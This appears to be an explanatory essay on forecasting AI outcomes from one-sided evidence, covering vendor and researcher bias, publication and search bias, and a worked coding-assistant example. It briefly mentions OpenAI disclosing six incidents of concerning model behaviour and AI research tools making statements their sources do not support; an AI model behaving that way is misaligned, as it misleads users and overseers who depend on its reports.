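# Forecasting AI outcomes when the available evidence is one-sided

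## One-sided evidence and what a forecaster needs to know about it

A forecast puts a probability on an event before anyone knows whether it will happen, such as a drug passing its trial or a new kind of software spreading through an industry. People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) have plenty to read, but much of it comes from companies that sell AI, users who like it, or researchers who joined the field because they already expected a lot of it. This material has some value, but it isn't a fair sample, which makes it hard to forecast well from it.

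Suppose a software firm asks a forecaster whether an AI coding assistant will raise its developers' output by at least 10% within a year. The forecaster finds ten reports, all favourable. Vendors wrote five, developers who love the tool wrote three, and people with no visible stake wrote the other two. Every sentence in these reports may be true, but the forecaster cannot tell from them how many unfavourable reports would exist if people had had a reason to write them.

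The available evidence on AI coding tools is often one-sided. Research on developers' productivity relies mainly on surveys of their satisfaction, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). What developers report may not match what they ship. Companies that sell AI often publish figures that are related to productivity but don't measure it directly. For example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, a figure that *Vibe Coding* (2026) lists with similar ones. It measures how much code AI writes, not how much more the company gets done.

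*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) excluded self-reports and pooled 14 studies that measured output directly. The average gain from using AI was 0.33 standard deviations (Hedges' g). It was 0.73 in laboratories, but 0.19 inside companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the smaller figures differs reliably from zero. Studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08, against 0.50 for the rest, though chance could explain that gap. The studies end in 2025, so they describe older tools than the firm would buy today. Even so, a forecaster who had read them would start with a very different estimate than one who had read only the ten reports.

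### Where the lean comes from

The available evidence is one-sided when findings favouring one answer were more likely to be produced, published or found than findings against it. Such evidence may be true or false, since the definition covers only how it reached the reader. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a seller offering a closed box that may hold a diamond. The seller may state only true things but can leave things out. The seller points out a blue stamp on the box, and boxes with diamonds bear blue stamps more often than empty ones. Each remark like this is sound evidence, but a listener who treats each one as if it had turned up by chance will end up believing whatever the seller wants, provided there are enough signs to choose from.

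Evidence can become one-sided because the people producing it have a stake in the conclusion, because they are enthusiastic, or because only some of the honest results are selected. A correction for one of these causes may not work for another.

An interested source is a person or body that gains money, standing or influence if others believe a particular answer. Such a source can usually slant the evidence without committing fraud. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can shelve awkward internal findings, publish favourable ones, and fund academics who already agree with them. Companies can also choose methods that favour them. For example, Meta's researchers accepted a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) when measuring how its platform benefits well-being, while collaborations that looked for harmful effects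 on the 2020 US election applied stricter corrections. One of these collaborations found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a raw p-value of 0.015, but the result was not statistically significant after correction. In medicine, a review of 75 methodological studies found that industry-funded work reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other work (cited in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials). Independent tests help guard against this bias, as does a full list of what the company has tried. Registering a study's design in advance gives limited protection, since a company can try out several designs in private before it registers one.

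Researchers' beliefs can skew evidence even when they have no financial stake in the result. Psychotherapy researchers tend to get better results for the therapies they believe in; the Society of Clinical Psychology's *The Problem of Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Research* reports a moderate and fairly robust link across 30 meta-analyses. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the AI field. In the predictions it examined, people working on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did, though the group concedes that these specialists may have known more. Declarations of financial interests would not reveal these biases. It is more useful to ask well-informed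 people who did not choose the subject out of hope, or to have believers and doubters design a test together.

Selection among honest results is the easiest kind to miss, because no one involved is trying to favor a conclusion. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a hypothetical case in which ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, and someone collecting predictions records what they wrote. The others have no reason to mention it, so the collection skews early even though all ten wrote what they believed.

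The research nonprofit METR encountered a more serious version of this problem, with the bias in the opposite direction. In its first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks with AI took 19% longer. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they would hate to do without it. The experiment therefore lost the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. In the remaining sample, AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, and both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably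 larger. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation. Shorter experiments, better pay or fixed tasks might fix the sample, but investigating METR's motives would not.

### The numbers a forecaster uses

To put invented figures on the coding assistant example, suppose that ten of 40 earlier tools sold on a similar promise delivered. The base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable past cases, is then 25%. This is the same as odds of 1:3, or one chance for and three against. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If an independent trial would give a good result 60% of the time for a tool that works and 20% of the time for one that doesn't, a good result has a ratio of 3. It raises the odds from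 1:3 to 3:3, and the probability from 25% to 50%. A brochure that the vendor would print whether or not the tool works has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

Forecasts are scored once the outcome is known, and much of the record on AI comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments) on threats to humanity and on nearer-term questions such as AI benchmarks. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that began in 2025.

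The usual measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. XPT's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and its domain experts 8.6%, and it was one of several AI benchmarks on which both groups guessed too low, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Their Brier scores on this question are (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and Brier scores become informative when averaged over many questions.

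A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70 of every 100 events given a 70% chance should happen. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If a quarter of coding tools work, someone who gives every tool a 25% chance is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help a firm judge whether a particular tool is more likely to work than the others.

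Trend extrapolation continues a measured past trend, and its accuracy depends on the assumed rate of growth. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete with 80% success, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and an assumed doubling every six months would bring it to 3 hours in October. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

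### A biased source, a biased body of evidence, a wrong forecast

These are three different things, and a lot of bad reasoning about AI slides from one to the next without noticing.

A source's bias may not run in the direction its interest suggests, so the assumption that a seller's numbers are too high needs checking. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) pooled animal experiments on statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. Studies with industry money found an effect of 0.73 standard deviations, and studies without it found 1.99. Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company has reason to estimate a drug's effect conservatively before it pays for human trials and reason to favour the drug during them. The sample is limited, since industry alone paid for only three of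 the 63 studies. The written conclusions of the industry-backed papers also favoured the drug more often, even though their results favoured it less.

A body of evidence can be biased even when its contributors are not, as METR's second trial showed. Conversely, rival vendors who each publish against the other may together produce a fairly balanced literature.

Careful people are misled when they infer that a forecast is wrong because the evidence behind it is biased. Imagine ten AI products whose fans put the chance that each will raise output at 90%. A forecaster who distrusts fans says 30% every time. If seven of the ten succeed, the fans' average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 and the forecaster's is 0.37. If three succeed, the fans score 0.57 and the forecaster 0.21. The fans were equally biased in both cases, and only the products differed. Even when seven succeeded, the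 fans were overconfident, and a flat 70% would have scored 0.21. Enthusiasm may also be a consequence of quality. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues explain in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* that critics of the psychotherapy findings object that researchers may favour a therapy because it works.

When people try to correct for a slanted source, they sometimes correct too much and sometimes too little. In a randomized experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, summarized in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012), physicians were less willing to believe and act on a drug trial if industry had funded it. They discounted large, well-designed trials as well as weak ones.

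*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) reports the opposite failure. Students predicted how many of 20 mock jurors would side with the plaintiff in a series of legal disputes. Some students read only one side's arguments, knowing that the jurors had read both. Those who read the plaintiff's case predicted 12.3 votes on average, and those who read the defendant's case predicted 9.5. Both groups were also more confident than students who had read both sides, giving narrower ranges of uncertainty. In a later experiment, the gap between the two one-sided groups was 7.1 votes, and it shrank to 2.7 when students first rated the likely strength of the unseen side. Legal vignettes are very different from AI forecasts, but a forecaster can make the same rating in a minute.

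Evidence can be slanted towards alarm as easily as towards hype. AI Impacts, the group that warned of over-optimistic experts, has faced the charge that its survey of AI researchers exaggerates the risk of catastrophe because the people behind it belong to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about that risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that she has written at length against the case for extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. Her team had also tried to recruit more respondents. That can make a sample more representative, but it does not resolve a complaint about who chose the questions.

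All this suggests an order of work for a forecaster with ten favourable reports. The forecaster first traces how the reports came to exist, because the remedy depends on whether vested interest, enthusiasm or honest selection made them one-sided. They then search in a way that allows contrary findings to turn up. They weigh each report only after that search, since a favourable trial means less if three unfavourable ones went unpublished. If there is a research literature, its averages need correcting for unpublished results. The forecaster then checks how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out, which guards against discounting favourable evidence automatically. They now have a numerical estimate that critics can challenge. If a serious opponent still disagrees, the two can work out together what evidence would change either one's mind. The forecaster combines the estimates last, after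 each has survived some scrutiny.

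## Finding out who produced the evidence and what was left out

The forecaster with ten favourable reports on the coding assistant can start with a table that has one row for each report or group of reports. Its columns record who paid for the work, what the author gains if readers believe it, and whether it would have been published if the result had been unfavourable. Two more columns, which are easy to forget, list the people who could have spoken but didn't and the original source, because reports often repeat one another. The table for the ten reports might look like this, with invented details.

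| Reports | Who paid | What the author gains | Would it have appeared anyway? | Who stayed silent | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4, vendor brochures | Vendor | Sales | No | Customers who cancelled | Vendor's customer survey |
| 5, vendor case study | Vendor | Sales | Probably not | Firms whose pilots failed | One firm's pilot |
| 6–8, developers' posts | Nobody | Standing among fellow users | Unlikely | Developers who gave up in a day | Their own experience |
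| 9, magazine article | Advertisers | Readers | Perhaps | Customers who cancelled | Vendor's customer survey |
| 10, university trial | Public grant | A publication | Probably | Developers who declined to join | Its own data |

Five of the ten reports rest on the same customer survey, so there are only six separate pieces of evidence. The university trial is the only one that would probably have been published whatever its result. The tool may still work, and the forecaster now knows whom to ask next, starting with the customers who cancelled.

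Forecasters usually have to guess whether a result would have been published whatever it showed, though contracts can help. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they worry about trade secrets. The worry may be sincere, but if a company can hold back an evaluator's report, someone who reads three reassuring evaluations can't tell whether the company withheld a fourth. It helps to find out who makes the final decision on publication before treating an evaluator as independent.

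Repetition is easier to spot. In late 2025 WIRED reported, from four sources close to the matter, that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. Gizmodo, Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, and CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) all retold the story. The phrase WIRED used for the research in its own headline, "drifting into AI advocacy", is much milder than "hiding the truth" or "pushing propaganda". A forecaster who counts these as four separate reports counts WIRED's sources four times. OpenAI's reply, that it had only expanded what the team does, belongs in the same row.

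### Why early dates for human-level AI are published more often

In 2015, AI Impacts considered similar questions about a collection of public predictions of human-level AI that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had assembled. AI Impacts gave five reasons why people who expect AI early are more likely to appear in such a collection.

People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which is probably weak evidence of what most people believe. This tendency should make both very early and very late dates for human-level AI more common in published forecasts. Concern about the near future favors only early dates, because someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason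 to print the earlier forecast.

Another reason is recording error. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human. Kapor bet that this would not happen (Kurzweil, 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*), but the MIRI collection counted only Kurzweil's forecast as a prediction. The collection also contained several estimates of 70 years from a group whose members had apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". It recorded the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and left out the other two. If the question had been about 30 years, the same method would have produced predictions of 30 years. AI Impacts has since corrected at least part of this. Leaving Kapor out was a mistake whoever wins the bet. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Before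 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance of winning.

Sceptics who stay silent, like the authors with later forecasts in the example of the ten books about 2050, are harder to add back to the evidence because there is no record to correct. The fifth reason is that optimists are more likely to enter the field.

AI Impacts estimated the size of the first four effects by comparing public statements with surveys. People usually agree to take a survey before they see the questions, they answer anonymously, and they don't need a striking opinion to take part. Median dates in surveys were less than a decade later than those in statements, an estimate AI Impacts calls very rough. The comparison can't measure the fifth effect, because a survey of experts will include the same optimists.

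AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares predictions of human-level AI made since 2000 by different groups. The median date was 2033 for researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did. The groups are small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from each of the other two groups. The overall median of 2042 therefore depends heavily on who was in the sample.

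AGI researchers' forecasts are roughly two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. This gap could come from selection, from expertise that lets the people closest to the work see something others can't yet, or from AGI researchers underestimating how long their own projects will take, as most people do. Grace compared the shapes of the groups' distributions and found that all three explanations fitted about equally well. AI Impacts therefore treats the gap as a rough upper limit on the selection bias, and notes that part of it may be undue pessimism among the people who stayed out of AGI research. Adding 20 years to every AGI researcher's forecast would assume that expertise explains none of the gap, and forecasters who expected less of AI capabilities have often turned out to be wrong.

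*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats the worry about optimists, citing AI Impacts. But outsiders don't always expect AI later. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, supposing that they do so before 2100. Superforecasters, who did not choose AI as a career, gave a median of 2047, while experts gave a median of 2050. The wording of a question can also matter more than the choice of respondents. AI researchers gave median dates more than 69 years apart depending on whether they were asked about the "full automation of labor" or about machines that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person. A forecaster who allows a decade for publication bias but never checks the wording may leave the larger error uncorrected.

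### How common company involvement is

Several teams have counted how often companies take part in AI research. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) searched author affiliations in the main archive of language-processing research for corporate abbreviations and brand names. Of 58,687 usable papers, 27.65% had at least one author at a company, and 2.68% had only company authors. The share with at least one company author stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. It was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, and 18% at workshops. Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whether or not it affects the author's judgement.

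Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured company funding rather than employment by searching the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging such funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. This is much lower than Bosten and Kleinberg's figure, partly because an author can work for a company without the paper acknowledging a grant from it, and partly because authors sometimes leave funders out.

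Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with none. A forecaster who reads the best-known papers first will therefore see company-funded work more often than its share of the literature would suggest. The citation gap is not evidence of bias, since companies also build widely cited tools, such as Meta's PyTorch. The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weaker than the paper's full title suggests. Company-funded papers cite one another about 2 percentage points more than average, but the difference is even larger for the other two groups.

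Both counts probably miss a lot. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records of their authors' funding, employment and collaboration. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had a tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recent enough for the journal's rules to require disclosure. Readers could have found a tie in only 20% of them. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one. About a third of the academic editors also had such ties. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. That fits the suspicion that companies steer attention towards users, but doesn't prove it. The rate in AI research may be different.

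Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 review of technology research relies on individual cases rather than a systematic sample. It is useful mainly for showing how money can shape a field without corrupting anyone in it. For example, drug companies once funded scientists whose methods tended to show that certain heart-rhythm drugs were safe. The scientists believed in their methods, and the funding helped them rise to prominence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also report that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, while a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. This suggests that some funding may have gone undisclosed, but it doesn't measure how much, because it compares a count of people with a count of papers.

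### Whether company money changes results

None of those counts compares what company-funded and independent researchers found when they studied the same question. The evidence on that comes largely from medicine, in large part because of disclosure. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that most clinical trials declare who paid for them, so analysts can separate them cleanly by funder. Analysts can't do this reliably in a field where more than half the ties go undeclared.

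The main source is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, the 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues that produced the earlier figure on favourable conclusions. It pools papers that together compare more than 8,000 trials. In the review, efficacy results also favoured the product 1.27 times as often in company-sponsored studies as in independent ones (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The difference is real but far too small to justify ignoring sponsored studies.

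The usual checks on study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomization and selective reporting, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). Their conclusions matched their results less often, so it helps to read the results before the conclusions. The comparison can't rule out that companies back products that are more likely to work, although Lundh and colleagues attribute the gap to bias.

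The bias seems to be larger where the right answer is in doubt. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* covers 89 economic evaluations of statins, the same cholesterol drugs for which company-funded animal studies had found smaller effects. None of the 54 sponsored evaluations reached a neutral or unfavourable conclusion, against 13 of the other 35. Nearly all of that difference came from studies of prevention in people without heart disease, where 11 of 19 unsponsored studies were neutral or unfavourable. For people who already had heart disease, almost all the studies favoured the drugs, and funding made no clear difference. Economic evaluations depend on assumptions their authors choose, so they resemble forecasts of AI's effects more than laboratory trials do, but how far the drug industry's numbers carry over to AI is unknown.

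### Sources that lean the other way

The table also needs rows for people who expect little from AI, or a lot of harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that an article urging caution about AI regulation had 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and the founders of several companies. That count is easy to check, so it doesn't matter much who made it. But Casper and colleagues also want more regulation, and they gain if readers decide that the existing evidence understates AI's risks. That broader claim needs support from someone who doesn't share their aims.

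Krueger also co-wrote *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), so the two works are not fully independent. In interviews conducted in 2025, 20 of 25 AI researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers had invited 182 people. Many of the invitations went to authors and workshop participants already working on related subjects, and others went to people recommended by earlier interviewees. The interviewers looked for dissenters, but researchers who find the idea silly had less reason to spend an hour being interviewed about it.

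The same interviews show how scepticism can become a professional habit. One professor said that academics who don't criticize look uninformed. A doctoral student said that talk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". At the leading AI companies, managers encourage staff to discuss an intelligence explosion, and interviewees said that "deep believers" leave universities to join them. So when company researchers and academics disagree, part of the disagreement existed before either group looked at the evidence.

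Warnings from inside a company may also be self-interested. IBTimes UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026) reports the investor's accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic use fears about AI to build hype before possible share sales. Burry may be right, but an investor can also make money when AI shares fall. Staff who resign with a warning have given up a salary, which makes their warnings more credible, but people who leave contented seldom announce it. CNN (2026) describes a wave of departures that included the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who wrote that "the world is in peril". Those who stayed may disagree or may not feel free to speak. A former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2024) described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on AGI's risks.

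| Source | Who paid | What the author gains | Would it have appeared anyway? | Who stayed silent | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Academic employers | Support for regulation | The count of affiliations, probably not | Authors of the criticized article | Their own check |
| Field and colleagues | Probably an AI safety training programme | A publication, attention to a risk | Probably | 157 people who were invited but not interviewed | Their own interviews |
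| Burry, in IBTimes UK | Nobody known | Perhaps trading profits | Unlikely to make news | Investors who believe the warnings | Burry's own remarks |
| Departing staff, in CNN | Former employers | Standing, perhaps a new post | No | Staff who stayed or left contented | Each person's statement |
| Landymore | The news site | Readers | Unlikely | OpenAI economists with no complaint | WIRED |

Like the vendor's brochures, most of these sources would have been less likely to appear if their message had been the opposite. A forecaster who balances five brochures with five exposés therefore has two slanted sets of evidence, and there is no particular reason to think the midpoint between them is right.

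### When a source's interest matters little

A source's motives matter least when anyone can check the claim. If a vendor publishes a program that its tool wrote, a reader can run it, and if a company releases a computer-verified proof, the theorem holds regardless of who paid for it. But the reader still can't see how many attempts failed. One success shows that a system can do something. To judge whether it does so reliably, or will pay for itself across a whole firm, the reader also needs to know about the failures, so the source's motives matter more for those claims.

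Statements against interest also deserve extra weight, provided the forecaster has correctly identified the speaker's interest. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). A company would normally prefer not to publicise such incidents, though Burry sees the disclosures as advertising. OpenAI made them under a new framework for reporting misbehaviour, which helps the forecaster more than guessing at motives, because a standing rule about what to publish makes it harder to report selectively. Letting an outsider check which incidents the company had left out would help even more.

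Registering a study's design in advance is a weaker sign that its results are reliable than people tend to assume. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 company-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 89.7% of trials with a public protocol and 84.0% of those without one, a difference that chance could explain. In technology research, the company often controls the setting as well as the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a pre-registered collaboration on the 2020 US election during which Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. These measures reduced such content during the study, and reviewers did not know about them when they assessed the work.

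Registration is much more useful when outsiders collect the data. The firm in the example could collect its own data on a small scale by randomly assigning its developers' tasks to be done with or without the assistant and deciding beforehand what to count. The firm would gain nothing from a misleading result, but the manager who has already asked for the budget might.

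## Searching so that contrary evidence can turn up

The source table covers only the reports the forecaster has already found. All ten reports on the coding assistant were favourable, perhaps partly because of how the forecaster searched. The wording of queries, the ranking of results and the choice of where to look can each skew what a forecaster finds. This search bias can make balanced evidence look one-sided and one-sided evidence look unanimous.

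### How a search skews the evidence

The skew starts with the search queries people write. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one of them, 768 people gave their views on topics such as future gas prices and then wrote a query to learn more. A rater who didn't know the hypothesis judged that between 9% and 34% of the queries leaned one way, depending on the topic. The lean tended to match what the writer already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Few people do this on purpose; in a similar study about food and drink, 8% said they had wanted to confirm a belief.

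Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's opinions afterwards leaned towards their assigned phrase. The gap between the two groups was 1.39 standard deviations for nuclear energy, 0.54 for future gas prices and 0.29 for future crime rates. In another test, 251 people saw identical results but believed that these came from different queries. Their opinions did not differ, so the search results seem to have caused the gap. The studies did not measure whether people's beliefs were correct, and they mostly avoided topics on which people refuse to change their minds.

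A one-sided query does little harm if the search engine returns both sides anyway. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this point, attributing the bias to the combination of the searcher's strategy and the search environment. Most search engines rank pages by how well they match the query, so a one-sided query tends to return one-sided results.

Ranking also varies for reasons that have nothing to do with the evidence. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and compared Google's ordinary results, the AI Overview that Google often places above them, and its Gemini chatbot. On average, the ordinary results and the AI Overview shared 18% of their combined sources, and Gemini and the AI Overview shared 11%. Trivial edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's", also changed the rankings.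 On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, two runs of the same query scored 0.69 for AI Overviews, and a query and its edited version scored 0.49. Ordinary search was steadier, at 0.86 and 0.74. Different sources may still support the same conclusion, but a forecaster who runs one query on one tool sees a small and somewhat arbitrary sample of them.

A search tool can't retrieve a page that doesn't exist or that it can't use, however carefully the forecaster words the question. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, *Nature* and Wiley, because they block the Google crawler that supplies it. A null result in *Nature* or a Wiley journal would therefore be missing from Gemini's sources. Text that takes little effort to produce is also becoming more common, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that four popular AI search engines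 cite AI-generated pages.

AI assistants narrow the evidence further when they summarize search results. ChatGPT's search tool cites a median of three sources, according to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), while a page of Google results lists nine or ten. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 debate questions to AI research tools in August 2025. Many questions were loaded, such as one asking why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. Between 55% and 95% of the answers from five "deep research" tools, which write long reports from many sources, had no statement in favour or none against. The tools have changed since then, and a one-sided answer is right for some questions, but a forecaster can't count on a long report with many links to correct a slanted question.

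Wording seems to matter less once the evidence is fixed. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same clinical trial summaries and asked either whether a treatment worked or whether it didn't. Answers to the two wordings agreed on the direction of the evidence 72% of the time, compared with 76% when the models got the identical question twice. Wording had a larger effect in longer conversations in which the user kept pushing one view.

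Another problem is how models choose between conflicting documents. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) found that models were more likely to side with a web page when it included an added line saying it was about the user's question, but not when scientific references were added. Those models are now old, but *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 newer open-weight models. They generally favoured government and newspaper sources over social media, but showing them the same social media claim twice was enough to reverse that preference, even when both copies came from one user. The test used invented facts and allowed no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may do better. Still, five of the forecaster's ten reports repeat a single vendor survey, and an assistant may treat that repetition as support.

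Deciding when to stop searching can mislead even someone who judges each report fairly. Suppose reports on a tool are evenly split between favourable and unfavourable and arrive in random order, and a reader stops as soon as the favourable ones lead by two. The reader has about a two-in-three chance of reaching that point within 20 reports.

### A search plan

The forecaster should write down a probability before searching, along with the planned queries, the places to look, what would count as a favourable result and when to stop. Some evidence suggests that thinking about the other side this early helps. Leung and Urminsky asked some people, before they searched, how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite query. This roughly halved the gap in beliefs between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point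 scale. Searching a second time did not help, though only 130 people took part in that study.

Imagining the opposite query only halves the gap, so it is better to run it. A search for "AI tool raises output" is then paired with one for "AI tool no effect", and both get the same amount of reading. Leung and Urminsky tested a similar approach with a search engine that showed 770 people either the results for their own query or a mixture of results from both sides. The mixture changed people's opinions, and they rated it just as useful and relevant as the results for their own query. Wan and colleagues noticed that opposite queries sometimes return many of the same pages, in which case the second search takes only a few minutes.

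A search for contrary evidence should use the words that someone reporting it would use. "AI tool useless" finds complaints, while "no significant difference", "did not improve" and "pilot ended" are more likely to find results. With an AI assistant, each query should go in a new conversation, and it is safer to ask for a list of studies than for a verdict. The forecaster then has to open the studies, because they may not support what the assistant says. In the *DeepTRACE* audit, the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported ranged from 12.5% for OpenAI's deep research tool to 97.5% for Perplexity's.

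Some queries should not mention the product. A search for the assistant's name mostly finds writing by people who have something to say about it, especially its vendor. A search for the outcome, such as how long software teams take to finish a task, can find studies that tested AI along with other factors and found that it made little difference.

Some sources include evidence regardless of whether it makes anyone look good. Official statistics cover firms that never wrote a case study. Trial registries list studies before their results are known. False statements in company filings and court records can bring penalties, so a vendor's annual report may describe customer losses that its brochures omit. The forecaster should search separately for replication attempts and retraction notices, because striking results often keep circulating after failing to replicate or being retracted, as happened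 with a retracted study of ChatGPT and learning. Criticism of a study appears after it is published, so the forecaster should also check later papers that cite it.

Researchers who write systematic reviews have developed rules for when to stop reading. *When to stop reviewing* describes one method, in which a team with 10,000 records reads a random 100, finds that five are relevant, estimates that about 500 are relevant overall, and stops once it has found that many. The sample is too small to give a precise estimate, because five in 100 is compatible with about 160 to 1,130 relevant records. Another rule is to stop after a long run of irrelevant records, but *Guidance for using artificial intelligence for title and abstract screening* says its reliability is uncertain. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* recommends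 that a rule state what share of the relevant studies it aims to find and how confident the team is of having found that share.

A forecaster with an afternoon can do a rough version of this. If 300 results remain unread, the forecaster can check 30 at random. If none is relevant, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 30 of the 300 are, though that may not be good enough. A simpler rule is to stop when two successive pairs of queries add nothing new, or after four hours. Those numbers are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents the forecaster from stopping at a convenient moment.

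### The coding assistant, searched again

The table below applies the plan to the question of whether the assistant will raise developers' output by at least 10%. All its numbers are invented. It counts separate pieces of evidence, so the original ten reports count as six.

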